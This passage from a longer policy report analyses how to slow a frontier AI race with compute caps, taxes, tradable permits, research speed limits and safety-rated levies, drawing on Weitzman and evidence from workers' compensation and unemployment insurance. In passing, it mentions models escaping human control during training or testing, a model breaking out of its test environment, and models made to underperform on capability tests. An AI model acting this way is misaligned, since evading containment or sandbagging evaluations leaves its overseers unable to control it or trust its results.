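Under the cap, developers keep the $35 billion they would pay the state under the tax, which is one reason they may welcome a common limit. If they agreed on the limit among themselves, competition authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel, so Amodei wants the US government to give frontier companies an antitrust waiver. According to The Times of Israel, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules for everyone.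 Having a legislature set the cap would meet his objection, but developers would still keep the money.

The extra profit also attracts competitors. With the earlier $5 billion entry cost, only four developers enter when there is no cap. With a cap of $10 billion each, a sixth developer would expect $6.7 billion before its entry cost, so six enter, and total compute is $60 billion instead of the $40 billion that four capped developers would use. The models in the previous section suggest that more competitors can make a race more dangerous, so a cap on each developer may also require a limit on the number of developers.

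The cap also needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. A developer that secretly spends $24.8 billion while its rivals obey the cap raises its expected profit from $15 billion to $20.5 billion. If the regulator catches every violation, a fine of $5.5 billion is enough. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be about $55 billion, and a developer that had just lost the race could not pay that much.

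### Limits per run, per developer and per year

A cap on compute per training run makes sense when the danger comes from the size of a single model. It does not limit a developer's total spending, so the developer can still use as much compute as it likes on experiments to find better training methods. The developer can also split its training into smaller runs to stay under the cap, as it could to stay under a tax threshold.

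A yearly limit on a developer's total research compute covers experiments, so it also slows the search for better methods. The regulator then has to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, suggests that governments pay for equipment that would restrict a data centre to running models from an approved list. A government could then enforce a limit on training without shutting down the chips that earn AI companies most of their revenue.

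Developers under a cap can still compete by hiring researchers. In the earlier case, each developer spends 70% of its budget on compute and 30% on salaries. If a cap halves its compute spending from $13.1 billion to $6.6 billion and it still spends $5.6 billion on salaries, the combined effect of its chips and researchers falls by 38%. As with a tax, the cap achieves less if researchers can easily replace chips.

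A government could also limit growth, for instance by forbidding any run more than 2.5 times as large as the previous year's largest. If the largest run now takes 10²⁷ operations and would otherwise grow fivefold a year, this limit holds it to 1.6×10²⁸ after three years instead of 1.25×10²⁹. A tax with the same effect would have to reach 700% by the third year. If each developer's limit depends on its own last run, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute can never catch up, and every developer has a reason to make this year's run wastefully large to raise next year's limit. Basing the limit on the industry's largest run leaves only the leader with that reason and allows laggards to catch up.

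Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute mentioned another option to The Times of Israel, restricting the electricity, water and other resources that data centres need. This is cruder than a compute cap. It wouldn't require counting operations, but, like a tax on electricity, it would also affect companies outside the AI race.

### Prices against quantities

Economists have argued for half a century over whether to control an activity by setting its price or by limiting its amount. If the government knows everything, the choice doesn't matter, because for every cap there is a tax that produces the same result. But the government doesn't know how much the prize in an AI race is worth to developers. Suppose it expects the prize to be worth $100 billion, and either imposes the 87.5% tax or caps total compute spending at $40 billion.

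| Actual prize ($bn) | Compute under the tax ($bn) | Compute under the cap ($bn) | Value to developers of one more dollar of compute under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 37.5 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | $1.88 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | $3.75 |

The tax sets the price of a dollar's worth of compute at $1.88 but leaves it uncertain how much developers will use, while the cap limits how much they can use but leaves the cost of the restriction uncertain. If the prize is only $50 billion, the cap has no effect, because developers would use less than $40 billion of compute anyway.

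Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974, worked out which kind of mistake is worse. He considered an amount q of something good, such as clean air, with a benefit B(q) and a cost C(q). For AI, q is the compute that developers give up, the benefit is the harm this prevents, and the cost is what the compute would have been worth. His measure of the advantage of a price over a quantity is

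Δ = σ²·(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C″ measures how fast the cost of giving up one more unit of compute rises as developers give up more. B″ measures how fast the benefit of giving up one more unit changes, and it is negative because developers give up the most dangerous compute first. σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating the cost of giving up one more unit. A price is better than a cap when Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of giving up one more unit rises faster than the benefit falls.

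Suppose the cost of giving up another dollar's worth of compute rises by 2 cents for every $1 billion given up, and the government's estimate of that cost is typically off by 20 cents. A tax then typically misses the intended cut by about $10 billion. If the benefit of giving up another dollar's worth falls by 1 cent for every $1 billion, the miss does little harm, and Δ, the tax's advantage over the cap, is $0.5 billion. If the benefit falls by 10 cents, Δ is −$4 billion and the cap is better.

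Weitzman found that prices do better when there are many producers with independent costs, because a single price leads those who can cut back cheaply to do most of the cutting. This hardly applies to a few frontier developers that buy similar chips from the same suppliers. When their costs rise and fall together, they count as one producer in Weitzman's formula.

The government's uncertainty about harm enters the formula only if it is correlated with its uncertainty about cost, which it probably is in an AI race. If AI turns out to be more powerful than expected, compute is both more valuable to developers and more dangerous, so a tax allows the most compute when the government would want the least. Weitzman's correction for this correlation implies that a cap is better, whatever the slopes, if the harm from compute rises by more than half as much as its value to developers.

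His formula also assumes that the producer's cost is a real loss to society. A factory that finds it very expensive to clean up should be able to pollute a little more, and a tax allows this. In the four-developer example, when the prize doubles to $200 billion, the tax lets developers buy another $40 billion of compute, but their extra purchases cancel each other out, so the flexibility has no value. Real developers also want more compute to meet customer demand, and a cap would stop them from buying it. The argument for a cap is therefore stronger for training the largest models than for compute in general.

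### If danger begins at a threshold

Weitzman's case for a limit is clearest where benefits change suddenly, such as when a little more pollution makes a river unfit for swimming. If a model became able to escape human control only at 10²⁸ training operations, stopping at 9×10²⁷ would be worth far more than stopping at 1.1×10²⁸. A government would then want to cap each training run below that threshold. A tax could not guarantee that runs stayed below it, because a developer could pay the tax and train the model anyway.

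Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether there is one. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ operations on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling within that range then adds about 15 percentage points to the risk of crossing it. Expected harm therefore rises steadily, which weakens the case for a cap over a tax. A government could still remove the danger by capping runs at 10²⁷, but it would give up everything that models up to a hundred times larger could safely do. It could also combine the two instruments by taxing runs below 10²⁷ moderately and larger runs at a prohibitive rate. Weitzman mentions a two-tier price as one alternative to a single price or quantity.

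A cap may also be easier to monitor than a tax. Weitzman notes that it can be cheaper to check whether someone has met a standard than to measure exactly how much they did. A tax authority has to count every operation, while a regulator enforcing a limit on each run can ignore the thousands of runs that are clearly below it.

### Tradable permits

A government can fix total compute and let a market set the price. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes a system modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute and require developers to hold permits. Developers could trade the permits, and revenue from auctioning them could pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

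In the four-developer example, the regulator could issue 40 permits, each for $1 billion of compute. If it auctions them, developers bid the price up to about $875 million per permit, the state collects $35 billion, and the outcome is the same as under the 87.5% tax. If it gives each developer ten permits free, the outcome is the same as under the cap, and the developers keep the $35 billion.

Christoph would also weight the permits by risk, so a developer that does well in independent evaluations would need fewer for the same compute. If all four developers need only 0.8 permits for each $1 billion of compute, the 40 permits cover $50 billion. To hold compute at $40 billion, a regulator would have to issue fewer permits as safety scores improved.

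Trading permits creates a problem that carbon markets don't have, because an AI developer, unlike a power station, gains when its rivals cut back. Suppose each of the four developers has ten free permits, and one offers the others $22 billion each for theirs. A rival that held out after the other two had sold could expect at most about $21.6 billion, so all three sell. The buyer then wins the whole prize at almost no further cost and keeps about $34 billion, more than twice what it expected before. A regulator could prevent one company from ending the race this way by limiting how many permits each company may hold.

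Even ordinary trading of compute permits can increase risk. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to permits, finds that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. If danger depends on the largest training run, a permit sold by a laggard to the leader raises the risk, because the laggard's reduction in compute doesn't offset the leader's increase. The paper supports letting companies save permits for later when a pollutant accumulates over time, but a developer that saved its compute permits for three years could use them all on one enormous run.

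*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and smaller companies, who could earn money by being efficient. The system limits the compute used to run models, not to train them, so it would do little to slow a race.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap on operations limits capability only as long as an operation achieves no more than before. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance with language models was halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. If efficiency grows a-fold a year, the cap has to fall each year by

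1 − 1/a

to hold capability still.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly cut in the cap needed to hold capability still | What a fixed cap of 10²⁷ operations is worth after two years, in today's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67% | 9×10²⁷ |
| 4-fold | 75% | 1.6×10²⁸ |
| 6-fold | 83% | 3.6×10²⁸ |
| 9-fold | 89% | 8.1×10²⁸ |

The last row may be realistic. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If algorithms used to improve threefold a year and AI doubles that pace, they improve ninefold a year, because two threefold gains multiply to nine.

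A cap set at a tenth of the compute where danger begins would leave a margin that better algorithms would use up in about two years with threefold annual efficiency growth, or about 15 months with sixfold growth. A cap in dollars, like the $10 billion in the example, loosens faster because chips also get cheaper.

Better algorithms also limit how much a cap can slow the race. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Halving the growth of compute to two-and-a-half-fold reduces the total to seven-and-a-half-fold, so developers take about 34% longer to reach any given level. Freezing compute altogether makes them take about two and a half times as long. These figures hold only if algorithms keep improving at the same speed. A strict cap on all research compute would slow developers more, because they need compute to test new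 ideas.

Lowering the cap on schedule would be difficult. A developer that finds a better method has a strong incentive to keep it secret from rivals and from a regulator that would cut its compute in response. The regulator could instead set a standard test and lower the cap whenever models trained at the limit score higher, but developers might then make their models underperform.

### Speed limits on AI research

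Amodei's proposals limit how developers use their models rather than how much compute they use. According to The Times of Israel, his September essay describes a range of international agreements. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. The hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

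In November, Anthropic's CEO recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. His proposed law would include safety standards that developers must meet before they advance further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). These standards would act as a cap that rises when safety work succeeds.

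Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But developers would keep using the previous model to improve the next one during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

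The gap between 14 and 90 days is what one would expect in a race. By Gan's formula, a 14-day wait is worthwhile for a developer acting alone only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least about 3.8%. For a 90-day wait, the required cut is about 24% if the developer waits alone and about 0.7% if all developers wait together. A law could therefore get developers to accept a wait that none would choose alone.

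Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one by one could give dangerous work official approval. A compute cap avoids judging each model, but somebody still has to decide where to set the cap.

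Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, better algorithms can't loosen it, but a developer may not know that it has broken the law until it has built the system. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". These threats would deter even a developer that couldn't pay a $55 billion fine. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

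Some proposals put a compute limit in a treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, drafted one in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the price used earlier, $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a run at that limit costs $1 million, so the treaty would rule out every frontier model. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but has given few specifics, according to Scientific American.

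### Compute thresholds in existing law

Several laws already set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model, but none of them caps that number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) discusses thresholds as a way for the law to identify the models that pose the greatest dangers and deserve regulators' attention.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Cost of such a run at $1 per 10¹⁸ | Main duties above it |
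|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $10 million | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | Publish safety information about new models, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |

A developer that crosses these thresholds can still train as large a model as it likes. The duties work like a small fixed fee. If they cost $20 million on a $1 billion training run, they add 2% to its cost, which would delay each new model by four or five days. The fee becomes a smaller share of the cost as runs grow.

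These laws do require developers to track the compute they use, as a cap would. A legislature could turn a threshold into a cap by banning runs above it or requiring a permit for them. It would also need a quick way to lower the limit as algorithms improve. The EU already has something like this, because the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

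## Levies that fall as safety practice improves

Unlike most of the taxes and caps described so far, a safety-rated levy charges a careful developer less than a careless one. The government sets a base charge that grows with a developer's size or compute, then multiplies it by a rating that falls as the developer's safety practice improves. At a base rate of 30%, for example, a developer that buys $18.75 billion of compute would owe $5.6 billion at a rating of 1, $2.8 billion at 0.5 and $8.4 billion at 1.5. Developers owe the levy whether or not they make a profit, so a better rating is worth as much to a loss-making start-up as to Alphabet. Jensen preferred a discount of this kind to changing the price of compute alone.

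### Rating a developer by its record

US insurers already rate employers this way when they sell workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work. *Experience Rating Plan Credibilities*, a paper for actuaries, gives the simplest version of the formula:

rating = Z × (actual losses / expected losses) + (1 − Z)

Expected losses are the average for similar companies, and Z is the weight the insurer gives to the company's own record. If a company's losses are 50% above expectation and Z is 0.4, its rating is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.2, so it pays 20% more than the average company. If Z were 1, it would pay 50% more, and if Z were 0, its record would not affect what it pays.

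The right value of Z depends on how informative a record is. According to *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide by NCCI, which calculates these ratings for most US states, a large employer's rating depends more on its own losses than a small employer's does. A new company without data gets a rating of 1. The formula also gives less weight to very large losses, because they are mostly bad luck. In the guide's example, it ignores the part of any loss above $250,000, and in most states it gives the first $18,000 of each loss more weight than the rest. Ten injuries that cost $5,000 each therefore raise a rating much more than one that costs $50,000. Since 2017, California's rating bureau, WCIRB, has ignored the part of a loss above a threshold that varies between employers.

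An AI levy is meant to prevent the losses that these rules leave out. Suppose a careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a careless one has a 1-in-100 chance. The careful developer has a 99.7% chance of getting through three years without a disaster and the careless one a 97% chance, so a clean record does almost nothing to distinguish them. If the regulator set Z at 0.4, both would have a rating of 0.6 until one of them caused a disaster. That developer's rating would then jump to more than 10, but only after the harm was done. For catastrophes Z therefore has to be close to zero, which gives every developer a rating of about 1.

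A regulator could count near misses instead of disasters, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, because they happen often enough to form a record. The levy would have to avoid rewarding developers for hiding them. In US workers' compensation insurance, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) counts only 30% of the cost of injuries that need only medical care when it rates employers, which gives them less reason to pay for those injuries without reporting them. But near misses are useful only if they predict disasters, and there have been too few AI disasters to check whether they do.

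The rating therefore has to rest mainly on what a developer does. It could start at 1 and fall by 0.3 for letting outsiders test each model before release, by 0.25 for protecting the model against theft, and by 0.2 for keeping staff who can stop a training run. A developer that did all of this would have a rating of 0.25. These numbers are invented, and a real regulator's numbers would also be guesses at first. Insurers can adjust theirs by comparing thousands of employers' safety records with later losses, but an AI regulator would have only a handful of developers and no relevant losses. The regulator would also need someone to check that developers follow these practices.

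### How large the discount must be

In the four-developer example, suppose a safety programme costs $2 billion. It also takes chips and staff away from making the model more capable, which lowers the developer's chance of winning from 25% to 23%. With a $100 billion prize, that loss is worth another $2 billion, bringing the total cost to $4 billion. On a base of $18.75 billion, the levy rate must fall by more than 21 percentage points to make the programme worthwhile. If the government set the discount to cover only the invoiced cost, about 11 points, no developer would take it up.

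The $4 billion is the same whether or not the rivals run the programme too. Here is what a developer expects to keep, in billions of dollars, before any levy:

| | All three rivals run the programme | No rival runs it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs it | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| The developer skips it | 8.25 | 6.25 |

If all four developers run the programme, their chances of winning return to 25% and it costs each of them only $2 billion. But each could still gain $4 billion before the levy by dropping it, so the discount has to stay above 21 points even after everyone has qualified. At 22 points, a developer that drops the programme while its rivals keep it pays an extra $4.1 billion in levy. It then expects to make $4.1 billion, slightly less than the $4.25 billion it would expect if it kept the programme.

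The size of the prize matters less than one might expect. With a bigger prize, developers lose more for each point of winning chance they give up, but they also spend more, and the levy discount applies to everything they spend.

| Prize ($bn) | Each developer's budget ($bn) | Programme's accounting cost ($bn) | Value of two lost points ($bn) | Cut in the rate that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
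| 50 | 9.4 | 2 | 1 | 32 points |
| 100 | 18.75 | 2 | 2 | 21 points |
| 200 | 37.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 points |

A regulator that underestimates the prize therefore errs on the generous side, as long as the cost of the programme doesn't grow too. It has more trouble with small developers. A company that spends $5 billion on compute would need a cut of 40 points to cover the $2 billion accounting cost alone, so even cutting a 30% levy to zero wouldn't be enough. The regulator could ask less of small companies, but that would let a company enter the race at a lower safety standard than its rivals.

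These figures hold budgets fixed, so they slightly overstate the cuts needed. If developers can change their budgets, a developer that qualifies for the lower rate also gets cheaper compute, so it buys more and wins more often. Starting from a 30% levy, a cut of about 16 points would then be enough for the first developer to qualify, and about 20 points would keep the last one from dropping out.

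The levy reduces compute purchases less as more developers qualify for the lower rate. A flat 30% tax on compute cuts the compute that developers buy by 23%. If all four developers qualify for a rate of 8%, the cut is only 7%. To keep the 23% cut after all four qualify, the rate would have to start at about 55% and fall to 30%. The government would then have to propose a far higher tax than any that Congress is considering and promise to refund almost half of it.

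The programme might also change who enters. Each developer expects to keep $4.25 billion once all four run it, so if entry costs $5 billion, as before, the fourth would stay out.

### A state insurer that charges for risk

A government could try to estimate each developer's risk and charge for it, instead of assigning points to practices. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state insure developers against disasters too large for any private insurer, and charge them for the cover. Trout starts from what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Neither a developer nor its insurer would have enough money to pay for a catastrophe caused by an AI system, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter the developer.

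The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages in smaller cases linked to catastrophic risk. Trout objects that this new use of punitive damages might violate the US Constitution, that such cases may be hard to find, and that juries would be guessing at the risk. Developers might also decide that their money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety.

Trout's scheme would require every developer that trains a model above a certain size to join and pay a fee for each training run. The threshold accounts for the efficiency of the training method as well as the number of operations, so it wouldn't loosen as algorithms improve, unlike a fixed limit on operations.

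A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate in a yearly survey how likely each one is. If experts think a training run has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $2 billion, and the fee would be about that. The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own systems. A developer that skipped the last survey couldn't train a new frontier model until the next one.

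Developers have a reason to understate the danger, and independent experts may not bother to think hard. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose experts are asked whether the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. They predict that 25% of their colleagues will say yes, but 40% do. In the standard version, each yes earns ln(40/25) = 0.47 points and each no earns ln(60/75) = −0.22. People tend to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves, so each expert expects their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts. They therefore expect to score best by answering honestly, provided that they expect most of the others to be honest too.

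Developers could still gain more from a low fee than from the survey payments, so Trout suggests raising the payments or leaving a developer's own answers out when calculating its fee. The second option removes a developer's reason to understate its own risk, but the developer can still gain by exaggerating its rivals' risk. Trout considers this useful because it stops developers from agreeing to keep all the estimates low, but it also means their answers about one another deserve little trust. Most respondents would be independent experts, developers that coordinated their answers would face heavy fines, and whistleblowers would get rewards.

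For the levy to be safety-rated, the survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained on a given amount of compute. A fee based on the answer would reward developers for training smaller models, but not for testing them better. Trout criticises the same flaw in the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for similar cover. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant.

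In a race, even a fee equal to the expected harm would be too low. Suppose the $2 billion programme prevents $3 billion of expected harm. The developer also gives up two percentage points of its chance of winning, but its rivals gain them, so the programme is still worth doing for society. The developer counts that lost chance as another $2 billion, which brings its total cost to $4 billion. Its fee falls by only $3 billion, so it skips the programme. The state would have to set the fee at least a third above the expected harm to make the programme worthwhile for the developer.

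At the other extreme, the fee is effectively a ban. If an agency valued a global catastrophe at $100 trillion, about a year of world output, the fee for a 1-in-1,000 chance of one would be $100 billion, as much as the whole prize. The insurance also could not pay out after a disaster that destroyed the government. Trout acknowledges this, and describes the programme as a kind of Pigouvian tax.

The fees would help pay for safety research that developers choose together. Under a matching rule called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $10 million each, the project gets $160 million, of which the government adds $120 million. If one developer gives the whole $40 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that many developers find useful. But a developer could secretly split its $40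 million among four front companies to get the same $120 million match, so the government would have to police this too. Trout says that both the survey method and the matching rule need more testing.

### When developers think the danger is small

Charging for harm works less well when the developer and the government disagree about how likely the harm is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator that can't see how optimistic the developer is.

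Suppose a product would earn $10 billion. The regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of harm to other people, an expected harm of $20 billion, while the developer thinks the chance is only 2%. If the law makes the developer pay after the harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $4 billion and releases the product. If the developer can't pay more than the $10 billion it earned, it would expect to pay only $1 billion even if it agreed with the regulator about the risk.

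Charging before the harm solves part of the problem. The regulator can use its own estimate, and a $20 billion charge stops the release whatever the developer believes. The difficulty in the model comes earlier, when the developer tests the product on a limited group of users. The chance that the test reveals how harmful the product is equals

(μ/κ)^α

where μ is the number of testers, κ is the number that guarantees an answer, and α is less than 1, so each extra tester adds less information than the one before. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a test with 40,000 people has a 20% chance of giving an answer, and a test with 160,000 has a 40% chance. More testers also mean more harm if the product is dangerous.

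An optimistic developer wants too large a test because it ignores most of the harm to other people and because it expects good results, so it puts a higher value on getting them. With α at 0.5, a developer that sees twice the benefit for each dollar of harm wants four times as many testers. A charge equal to the regulator's estimate of the harm makes the developer account for that harm but doesn't correct for its optimism. To do that, the charge would have to be higher for more optimistic developers. The regulator couldn't set such rates by asking developers what they believe, because they would all claim to be pessimistic. A single rate would be right only on average, and the most optimistic developers would still test on too many people.

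Trout worries that a developer has a reason to understate danger if its fee rises with the danger it reports. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, by contrast, the charge corrects for optimism, so the developer has a reason to overstate the danger. In both cases, a regulator shouldn't base a developer's charge on that developer's own report.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can do better by deciding in two stages. It first either allows full release or limits the developer to a test with a fixed number of users. After seeing the test results, it either allows wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. This works because no developer in the model is more pessimistic than the regulator. Every developer wants a test at least as large as the limit, so they all test on exactly that many users, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. The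 policy also works when a developer can't pay for all the harm its product causes.

A tax can achieve the same result if it has a cliff, a point at which the amount owed jumps sharply. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that takes all of a developer's revenue if the developer departs from the approved plan. A tax that charges the same amount for each extra user does not achieve this result. A safety-rated levy could also have a cliff, with a prohibitive rate for any developer that releases a model without passing a required set of tests, and a gradual discount for practices beyond the minimum.

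The gradual part of the levy also gives developers that think AI is harmless a reason to invest in safety. Such a developer won't run a $2 billion safety programme for fear of lawsuits, but it will run one to save $4.1 billion on its levy, because the saving doesn't depend on its view of the danger.

The case for approval is less settled than the proof suggests. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published as an NBER working paper, found that mandatory testing or approval wasn't enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. In the 2026 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues say that charges after harm work well if developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk. The model also judges the best outcome by the regulator's own estimate, so a regulator that is wrong about the danger will approve or ban the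 wrong products.

The model has only one developer, so it does not include a race. With several developers, a leader that waits for approval gives its followers time to catch up, although they face the same wait later. The model also assumes that a developer can withdraw a product that turns out badly. If it can't, a test is no safer than a release, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should either allow or forbid each system outright. This would apply to an AI system that could escape human control during testing. Some developers stage their releases voluntarily. The revision cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

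### Levies and liability insurance

A government could also require developers to buy ordinary liability insurance and let insurers charge careless developers more. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, and the victims get paid, while a levy guarantees neither. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that clear liability and mandatory insurance would lead insurers to study the risks and develop safer designs. But a catastrophe fails two of the conditions for insurability that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies to AI, because insurers can't assess the risk or know the most they could lose.

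The US scheme for nuclear accidents divides losses into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Under the same scheme, the private layers would cover a little over 1% of a $1 trillion AI disaster, so premiums would hardly reflect the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that government backing can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government can require security measures and contributions in return. A safety-rated levy could be that contribution, charging for the government's layer while private insurers price the layers below it.

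## The record of risk-rated charges in other industries

For decades, governments have charged firms in other industries according to how safe they are, but none has yet charged AI developers this way. The results seem to depend on how often losses happen, whether the regulator can measure what it wants to reduce, whether the rate is large enough for firms to care, and how easily firms can misreport.

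### Injuries at work

Under the rating formula used in workers' compensation, employers with more injury claims pay higher premiums. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (Tompa, Trevithick and colleagues, 2007) found moderate evidence that this prevents injuries. A later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no clear evidence that economic incentives work, although it missed some of the studies the earlier review had covered.

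Ontario increased the degree of experience rating for all firms in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found that all seven of its measures of claims fell after the change, including permanent impairments, which are harder to hide than a strained back. But claims were already falling before the change, and the study concluded that firms may have concentrated on managing claims and costs.

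An employer can reduce its claims without preventing injuries. Injured Workers Online, a Canadian advocacy site, describes employers who ask injured workers to take sick days instead of claiming, or promise the whole team a bonus if nobody reports an accident. The researcher who proposed experience rating in Ontario in the 1980s foresaw that employers might do this, according to The Safety Mag's *Experience ratings detrimental to workers and employers*. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* reports that a study in British Columbia found injured workers commonly fail to claim, though they may have reasons other than pressure from employers. In a critical review of the research, Mansfield (2012) complained that economists often don't ask whether a fall in claims means safer workplaces or suppressed claims.

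Workplace injuries are common enough to give a large employer a meaningful record, and workers' compensation premiums matter enough that employers pay to investigate and contest claims. The weakness of this record is that the employer influences whether anyone reports an injury.

### Layoffs and unemployment claims

US states pay for unemployment benefits with a payroll tax, and an employer's rate rises if more of its former workers collect benefits. From 1972 to 1984, Washington State instead charged every employer the same rate, either 3% or 3.3%. A federal law then required the state to go back to basing rates on employers' records. In 1985, rates ranged from 2.5% to 5.4% on the first $10,000 of each worker's pay, so the annual tax on a worker paid at least $10,000 ranged from $250 for employers with the best records to $540 for those with the worst.

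*Using a Natural Experiment to Estimate the Effects of the Unemployment Insurance Payroll Tax* (Anderson and Meyer, 1998) compared Washington with the rest of the country before and after the change. Claims fell by 10 to 18% from Washington's earlier rate, depending on how the analysis allowed for the business cycle. These estimates are imprecise, and some other states saw changes just as large without a similar reform. A comparison with neighbouring Oregon and Idaho gave a clearer result, a fall of about 8% after allowing for each state's unemployment rate.

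Employers also challenged more claims. Workers who quit or were fired for misconduct generally don't qualify for unemployment benefits, and denials on those grounds rose by 51 to 66%. Washington had been denying about 5% of roughly 42,000 monthly claims, so a 50% rise meant about 12,600 more denials a year. Denials on grounds that don't involve the employer, such as not looking for work, fell slightly, which suggests that employers were behind the increase. Some of their challenges were presumably justified.

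It is less clear how much the tax reduced layoffs. In Anderson and Meyer's study, employment became steadier over the year in only one of three versions of the analysis. The better evidence comes from *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and the Cyclical and Seasonal Properties of Unemployment* (Card and Levine, 1992), which used household surveys from 1979 to 1987. Temporary layoffs were rarer where employers paid more of the cost of their own layoffs, especially in recessions. Employers can't suppress answers to a household survey, so this looks like a real change in layoffs.

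But employers also discouraged eligible people from claiming benefits. *Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2022) also covers Washington, from 2005 to 2013. Only about 45% of the laid-off workers who probably qualified claimed benefits. When an employer began to contest more claims, fewer of its former workers applied. The lowest-paid workers were about twice as likely as those with mid-level pay to have an employer contest their claim. More than 20 companies sell services to help employers keep these taxes down.

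Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury's *Supplemental Appendix for Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-up* (2025) finds that how many laid-off workers claim benefits explains as much of the variation in employers' ratings as how many workers they lay off. It also estimates that weakening the rating by 10% would reduce employers' challenges to claims by about 16%. Employers already at the top tax rate, who pay nothing extra for another claim, seem to contest fewer claims, though the difference is noisy. A maximum rate on an AI levy would have the same flaw, because a developer already paying it would save nothing by becoming slightly safer.

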